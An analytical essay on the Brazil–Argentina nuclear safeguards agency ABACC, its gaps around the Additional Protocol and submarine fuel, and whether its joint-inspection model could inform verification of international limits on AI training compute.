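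The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to such failures. NTI (2021) traces it to how easily Iraq and North Korea had evaded the older rules. A country that accepts it also has to tell the IAEA about uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and take environmental samples there.

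A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, machine parts and trained people, and the wider declarations give the IAEA more chances to notice discrepancies. If a country reports mining more uranium than its known plants use, for example, inspectors can ask where the rest went. The method can still fail, because inspectors need a clue about where to look.

ABACC does not fill this gap, because its inspectors have no general right to search for hidden plants. In a 2016 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two countries might one day give ABACC authority to verify the absence of undeclared activities, which implies that it had no such authority then.

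Brazil and Argentina have also watched for attempts to widen the IAEA's powers by other means. From 2012 they questioned its "State-Level Concept", under which the agency would use all available information to judge a country as a whole instead of plant by plant. Brazil asked how the IAEA would use information from third parties and how it would score a subjective factor such as a country's "level of cooperation". The IAEA secretariat replied that the concept created no new obligations and would not replace the Additional Protocol. This reply eased Brazil's main concerns but did not close the gap in inspections.

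### The argument over the Additional Protocol

Brazil has given several reasons for refusing the protocol. It says countries without nuclear weapons have already done their part, while the nuclear powers have been slow to disarm. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil ruled out further NPT commitments until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials also want to protect the design of their centrifuges and the naval programme for which the navy developed them. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil argued at a 2019 NPT meeting that ABACC is a substitute for the protocol.

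According to the Carnegie analysis, disarmament is probably not the main concern for either country, and both worry more that rich countries will use non-proliferation as a reason to withhold technology, as the United States did in the 1970s and 1980s. The treatment of India has added to the sense of unfairness. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the usual ban on nuclear trade. The Additional Protocol that the IAEA approved for India a year later left out reports on fuel-cycle research, imports and uranium production, as well as the extra access for inspectors.

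Critics answer that the protocol protects secrets better than Brazil suggests. It provides for "managed access", which lets a country cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question. It also does not forbid nuclear submarines. As for disarmament, Brazil's neighbours have the most to gain from a check for hidden sites there, and they have no nuclear weapons to give up. The critics have the better case on the narrower claim that ABACC is a substitute for the protocol. A second inspectorate makes the checks on declared material more reliable, but it does not search for hidden sites, which is the protocol's main job.

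Argentina has opposed the Additional Protocol less firmly than Brazil. It exports reactors and has more to gain commercially from the added trust. After Mauricio Macri became president in late 2015, some of his key advisers favoured signing. In March 2016 Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and security specialists, replied that signing without Brazil would end the system the two countries had built over 25 years. That probably overstates the danger, since Euratom has continued its inspections even though its members have accepted Additional Protocols. But if only one of the two countries signed, the IAEA would know more about that country than about its neighbour, which would weaken the balance ABACC depends on. Argentina would prefer to decide jointly with Brazil, which in practice gives Brazil considerable influence over the decision.

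In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group eased the pressure on both countries. Its new guidelines limited transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries with an Additional Protocol, but Brazil and Argentina won an exception for members of a regional system of accounting and control. Brazil's foreign ministry announced that the group now recognised ABACC as an alternative to the protocol. Others pointed to the words "pending this" in the guidelines, which imply that the exception is for countries that have yet to sign. Piet de Klerk, then the group's chair, called the protocol "the norm" for such exports. Both readings have some support in the wording. But the exception has no deadline, so Brazil and Argentina can rely on it as long as the group keeps it.

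Neither country appears to have signed since. The IAEA's treaty record for Argentina, updated in early 2026, contains the Quadripartite Agreement but no Additional Protocol. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership* (2021) lists no protocol for Brazil as of May 2024, its latest entry for the country. They belong to a shrinking minority. At the end of 2024, 137 countries had both full safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force, and 47 had full safeguards but no protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The United States does not seem to be pressing Argentina in public. The two governments are negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement to replace one that expires in 2027, and the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina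 Joint Standing Committee* (2026) praises IAEA safeguards without mentioning the protocol.

### Hidden centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's wish to protect its centrifuges led to an open dispute in 2004. IAEA inspectors had come to Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, where a state company was preparing to enrich reactor fuel with machines the navy had developed. Panels hid the centrifuges from view. Brazil said it was protecting a valuable design from industrial spies. Some foreign analysts suspected it wanted to hide how much the design owed to foreign technology, or how much uranium the plant could enrich.

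Inspectors wanted to see the centrifuges because whether they make reactor fuel or bomb material depends partly on how pipes connect them and how many times the gas passes through. An operator could also feed in undeclared uranium and take out the product without recording either.

In late 2004 the two sides agreed to partial access. The inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but the centrifuges themselves stayed covered. The plant opened in 2006.

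The Quadripartite Agreement had left room for this kind of compromise. It lets a country ask for a separate accounting zone around a sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out. The country can also have the IAEA study secret design documents on its premises instead of sending copies to Vienna. At Resende, inspectors could compare the uranium entering and leaving the hidden part of the plant, check the piping for unexpected connections, and look for particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. They could do all this without learning how Brazil builds its rotors. But they were somewhat less able to judge the plant's full capacity, and these checks could not show whether Brazil had similar machines elsewhere.

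### Fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine

Submarine fuel is a harder problem because inspectors may be unable to reach the uranium for a time. Brazil and Argentina insisted on keeping the right to nuclear propulsion when they gave up nuclear explosives, so Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows "special procedures" for nuclear material in submarines and their prototypes.

A country that wants to use this article must notify the IAEA through ABACC and confirm that the material will not go into weapons. It then agrees with the IAEA on when the special procedures start and end and on what it will report. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material. The normal rules return as soon as the fuel goes back to another nuclear use. The arrangement cannot require the country to reveal classified information about the submarine or give the IAEA a veto over the project.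 Only the country and the IAEA conclude the arrangement, so Argentina has no formal vote on how Brazil's fuel leaves the ordinary system.

A hypothetical reactor core with 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 19 per cent would contain 190 kg of uranium-235, about two and a half significant quantities. Anyone who wanted a bomb would have to remove the fuel, process it and enrich it further, so the danger is not immediate. But if the fuel spent years in a sealed reactor, inspectors would have to rely on measurements taken before it went in and after it came out.

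Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks on such an arrangement, according to the IAEA's *Rapport du Directeur général* (2024). The talks were still under way in November 2025, when Japan's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2025) noted that technical discussions had accelerated and that the IAEA was regularly verifying design information. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, welcomed ABACC's part in the work and defended member states' right to talk to the IAEA in confidence. Australia has its own interest in that right because it is negotiating a similar arrangement for the submarines it plans to acquire with American and British help. InDepthNews expects the two cases to set precedents for later candidates such as Japan and South Korea.

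The submarine is now 13 years late, and the navy wants another $194 million a year, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026). The delay gives the negotiators more time, but Brazil will need an arrangement sooner if it wants special procedures for the fuel in a prototype reactor on land.

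## Judging whether the model fits other nuclear rivals and AI developers

No other pair of nuclear rivals had copied ABACC when Dunlap wrote about it in 2022. Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina, the directors Dunlap interviewed in 2014, named three conditions for founding such an agency: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence between the two countries, and a willingness to accept strict inspection.

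Peixoto thought experts had to make the two national accounting systems compatible before the presidents could decide to create an agency. Fernández Moreno put more weight on trust, which in her account began among engineers and spread to political leaders.

Both directors thought many countries would rather join a nuclear-weapon-free zone than a rigorous inspectorate. Dunlap counts 114 countries in such zones and two in ABACC. The comparison is a little unfair, since zone members accept inspection too. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all five zone treaties rely mainly on IAEA safeguards. But among zone members, only Brazil and Argentina have agreed to regular inspection by a neighbour's engineers.

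### Other nuclear rivals

India and Pakistan look the most promising of the rivalries Dunlap considers, because both have nuclear weapons and neither would have to accept a lower status. They have been nuclear-armed neighbours since 1998, and Dunlap thinks they could plausibly cooperate on the technical side of safeguards. Every January they exchange lists of their nuclear sites under an agreement not to attack those sites.

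But nobody checks those lists. India and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, so neither could promise what ABACC's inspectors confirm, that no nuclear material goes into bombs. A joint agency could cover only their civil plants, or police a future agreement to stop making bomb material. Their rivalry is also more dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) contrasts the animosity that drives the arms race in South Asia with the competition between Brazil and Argentina, which never became an arms race. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Dunlap considers the will to accept rigorous inspection the hardest of the three conditions for them to meet.

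The two Koreas tried something similar in the early 1990s, when they issued a joint declaration that provided for mutual inspections, but according to Baker they never agreed on how to carry them out. Sara Kutchesfahani's *Nuclear Diplomacy Between Brazil and Argentina* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2018) offered them the South American case as an "imperfect but important" lesson. South Korea has some of the technical groundwork, since its safeguards institute has had a cooperation agreement with ABACC since 2006. But North Korea now has nuclear weapons and South Korea has none. Brazil and Argentina opened similar plants to each other, whereas North Korea would have to expose an arsenal in return for access to power stations, and Dunlap sees no sign that it wants to.

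Fernández Moreno doubted that ABACC's model would take hold outside South America, while Peixoto believed that parts of its system could work even in the Middle East. That region has the same imbalance as Korea, because Israel is its only nuclear-armed state. It also has more than two rivals, so an agency run by any two of them would leave the others unsatisfied. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which makes political and military confidence a remote prospect.

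ABACC's techniques may be easier to adopt elsewhere than the institution itself. In *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, Luers points to its method of capturing uranium gas on alumina, which makes samples safer to transport, and suggests that its experts could help a future inspectorate verify nuclear disarmament.

### Who has cited the case for AI

Companies train their largest AI models by running thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. Some researchers want governments to limit this training because they fear that more capable systems could escape human control or help people build weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research. Each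 country would want evidence that the other was obeying these limits.

Nobody appears to have proposed a version of ABACC for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, and others use US–Soviet treaties such as the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and START, which limited long-range ones. The review does not mention Brazil, Argentina or ABACC.

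Individual papers follow the same pattern. Baker's study is based on the NPT, the US–Soviet treaties and the bans on nuclear tests. Brazil appears in its footnotes, once as a country that disclosed a formerly secret programme and once to show that standard IAEA safeguards satisfy the Treaty of Tlatelolco. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a US–China agreement could borrow from START. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight earlier agreements end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol, but not the Guadalajara Agreement. Luers does mention AI, but as a tool that ABACC could try in its own inspections.

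The omission is a little surprising, because ABACC's work is closer to the problem of tracking AI chips than US–Soviet inspections were. US–Soviet inspectors mostly counted finished weapons, while ABACC's inspectors track a material with everyday civil uses inside working industries. The IAEA does that too, but it isn't run by two rivals.

### How rare a joint agency is

In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days analysing a database of agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. Of these mechanisms, 61 were in two-party agreements, and in 58 of the 61 (95 per cent) the parties used their own inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen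 years and checked what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, gives the same percentage for the same 99 mechanisms but counts 33 treaties.

Neither team names the three exceptions. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database without listing its contents, so it is unclear whether ABACC is one of the three or is in the data at all. ABACC would also be hard to classify because its inspectors work for a joint agency but come from the other country. Either way, a joint agency between two rivals is rare. The teams counted mechanisms rather than treaties, and one treaty can include several. Their figures also show what governments chose, which may not be what would have worked best.

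The teams draw different lessons for AI. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate later. One reason for an inspectorate is that permanent institutions ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms in the data but carried out 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications, which deal with suspected violations.

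Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that bilateral exchanges will not be enough and propose a new multilateral organisation modelled on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

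In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the thoroughness of their compliance checks. START I scored highest, at 59, followed by its successor New START and the INF Treaty. The researchers attribute these scores to political symmetry, meaning that both superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks. They expect oversight of AI to remain selective and less intrusive.

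Brazil and Argentina fit Wan and colleagues' explanation because they had similar plants and secrets. They also gained findings that are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, a benefit that Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect only from institutions.

### Comparing uranium with chips

Proposals for verifying AI agreements have become more specific since 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable, though detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, favour attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to block forbidden computations without revealing the permitted ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*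 (2025) suggests trial inspections of the largest data centres, with inspectors checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring equipment.

| Element | Brazil and Argentina | AI proposals of 2025–2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | Uranium and plutonium, with a separate account for each zone | Chips that report their location (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse) | An agreed inventory of chips already in use |
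| Quantity that matters | One bomb's worth, such as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | A cap on the computing used for training (Scher and colleagues; Finke) | A stable link between computing and danger |
| Inspectors | Engineers borrowed from the other country's industry | Staff of a new international body (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | Pay that competes with AI companies |
| Protection of secrets | Panels over centrifuges, with measurements of what goes in and out | A data centre that both sides have verified, for confidential checks (Harack and colleagues) | Hardware that both sides trust |
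| Outside verifier | The IAEA, which makes its own measurements | An international AI agency (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) | An existing body with the legal right to inspect |
| Undeclared sites | Limited powers, since neither country has an Additional Protocol | Data on electricity and chip exports, and automatic inspections (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | A physical trace like stray uranium particles |

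Counting the chips may be the easiest part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could start right away if governments let them in. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could also track the chips from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would still miss chips smuggled or hidden before the count began, much as they would miss uranium that a country never declared.

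### Why a count of chips is not enough

An inspector can measure that uranium has been enriched to 90 per cent after the enrichment is done, but cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it has helped train a forbidden model or only answered customers' questions. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse write that computations leave no physical traces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Its example is a detector used under the INF Treaty to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by the neutrons coming from its warheads.

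Inspectors of data centres would therefore have to account for the chips' time as well as their number. Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A forbidden run would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, enough to complete a forbidden run even with every chip present and correctly counted. If the operator can prove what the chips were doing for 90 per cent of the year, 8.8 million chip-hours remain unexplained. That is about an eighth of a forbidden run, too little for one site but just enough for eight such sites working together. If better training methods later halved the computing needed for an equally capable model, four sites would be enough.

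This is the AI version of "material unaccounted for", and it is harder to manage. Critics quoted by Baker say the IAEA's significant quantities are two to eight times too high, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. The IAEA can also schedule inspections by estimating how quickly a country could make a bomb from its known stocks. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly.

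The operator also has to prove what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator keeps a log and the inspectors rerun part of the logged work to see whether the results match. This exposes the operator's code, so it has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Another proposal is to limit how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. A finished model sends out only text, so it can answer questions over a slow connection, but chips that train a model together must exchange far more data. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code. The compromise over Brazil's covered centrifuges at Resende worked similarly.

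### The rival's engineers as inspectors

ABACC's inspectors are good at spotting irregularities because they run similar plants at home. Similarly, an engineer who has built a large training cluster could probably tell from the cabling, cooling and power supply whether a site described as a customer-service centre was equipped for training, while a diplomat or a general inspector might not notice.

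That engineer would also learn the most from the visit. Someone who glimpsed a Brazilian centrifuge would still have needed special materials, precision workshops and years of testing to copy it. An AI engineer who picked up a better training method could try it in their own lab within days, given enough chips. Using inspectors from the rival's industry is therefore riskier in AI than it was in enrichment.

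One practical argument for the model is that it could make inspectors easier to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An international agency would struggle to recruit and keep such engineers. ABACC avoids this problem by borrowing its inspectors. But an AI company would want to keep out inspectors who return to work at a competitor's laboratory.

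Brazil and Argentina could accept the risk partly because each had about as much to lose as the other. American and Chinese AI developers are less evenly matched, though the gap is not large. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead. The leading country would give away more by exchanging inspectors, so it has more reason to insist on methods that keep people away from the code.

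### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have announced no inspections. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that China had presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States had not yet issued a matching statement. It warned that disputes over access, verification and relative advantage could hamper the talks, and that the more immediate problem might be whether the two bureaucracies could conduct them at all.

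The United States and China had already reached one narrow understanding in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to check that either side complied.

This is an early stage by the standard of the South American case. Brazil and Argentina took eleven years to get from their first nuclear cooperation agreement to ABACC. The United States and China have no shared method of accounting for chips, so they do not yet meet Peixoto's technical condition. Their experts could work on one before their leaders agree on any limit, as the Brazilian and Argentine working group did. Baker recommends a similar order for AI, starting with a limited system that governments could quickly extend, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

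### Rival companies

Companies face a legal obstacle that governments do not. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then have less choice or pay more. Each company may decide on its own to slow down, and its leaders may say so in public. A court would look for evidence that the companies had agreed to do it.

A corporate version of ABACC would supply that evidence, because it would be an explicit agreement. If its purpose was to enforce a joint cap on training, the companies would be agreeing to limit their own products. Through inspections, each company would also learn about its competitors' computing capacity and plans, which could help them coordinate in other ways. An arrangement that only checked whether each company had carried out its promised safety tests would probably be easier to defend, especially if an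 independent auditor did the checking and told the other companies only whether each had passed.

Governments could avoid much of the problem by setting the limits themselves and sending their own inspectors, as Chennery and colleagues recommend for the near term. Companies would then have no need to make deals with competitors or let competitors' engineers in. The state would still have to find inspectors who understand the technology as well as those engineers do.
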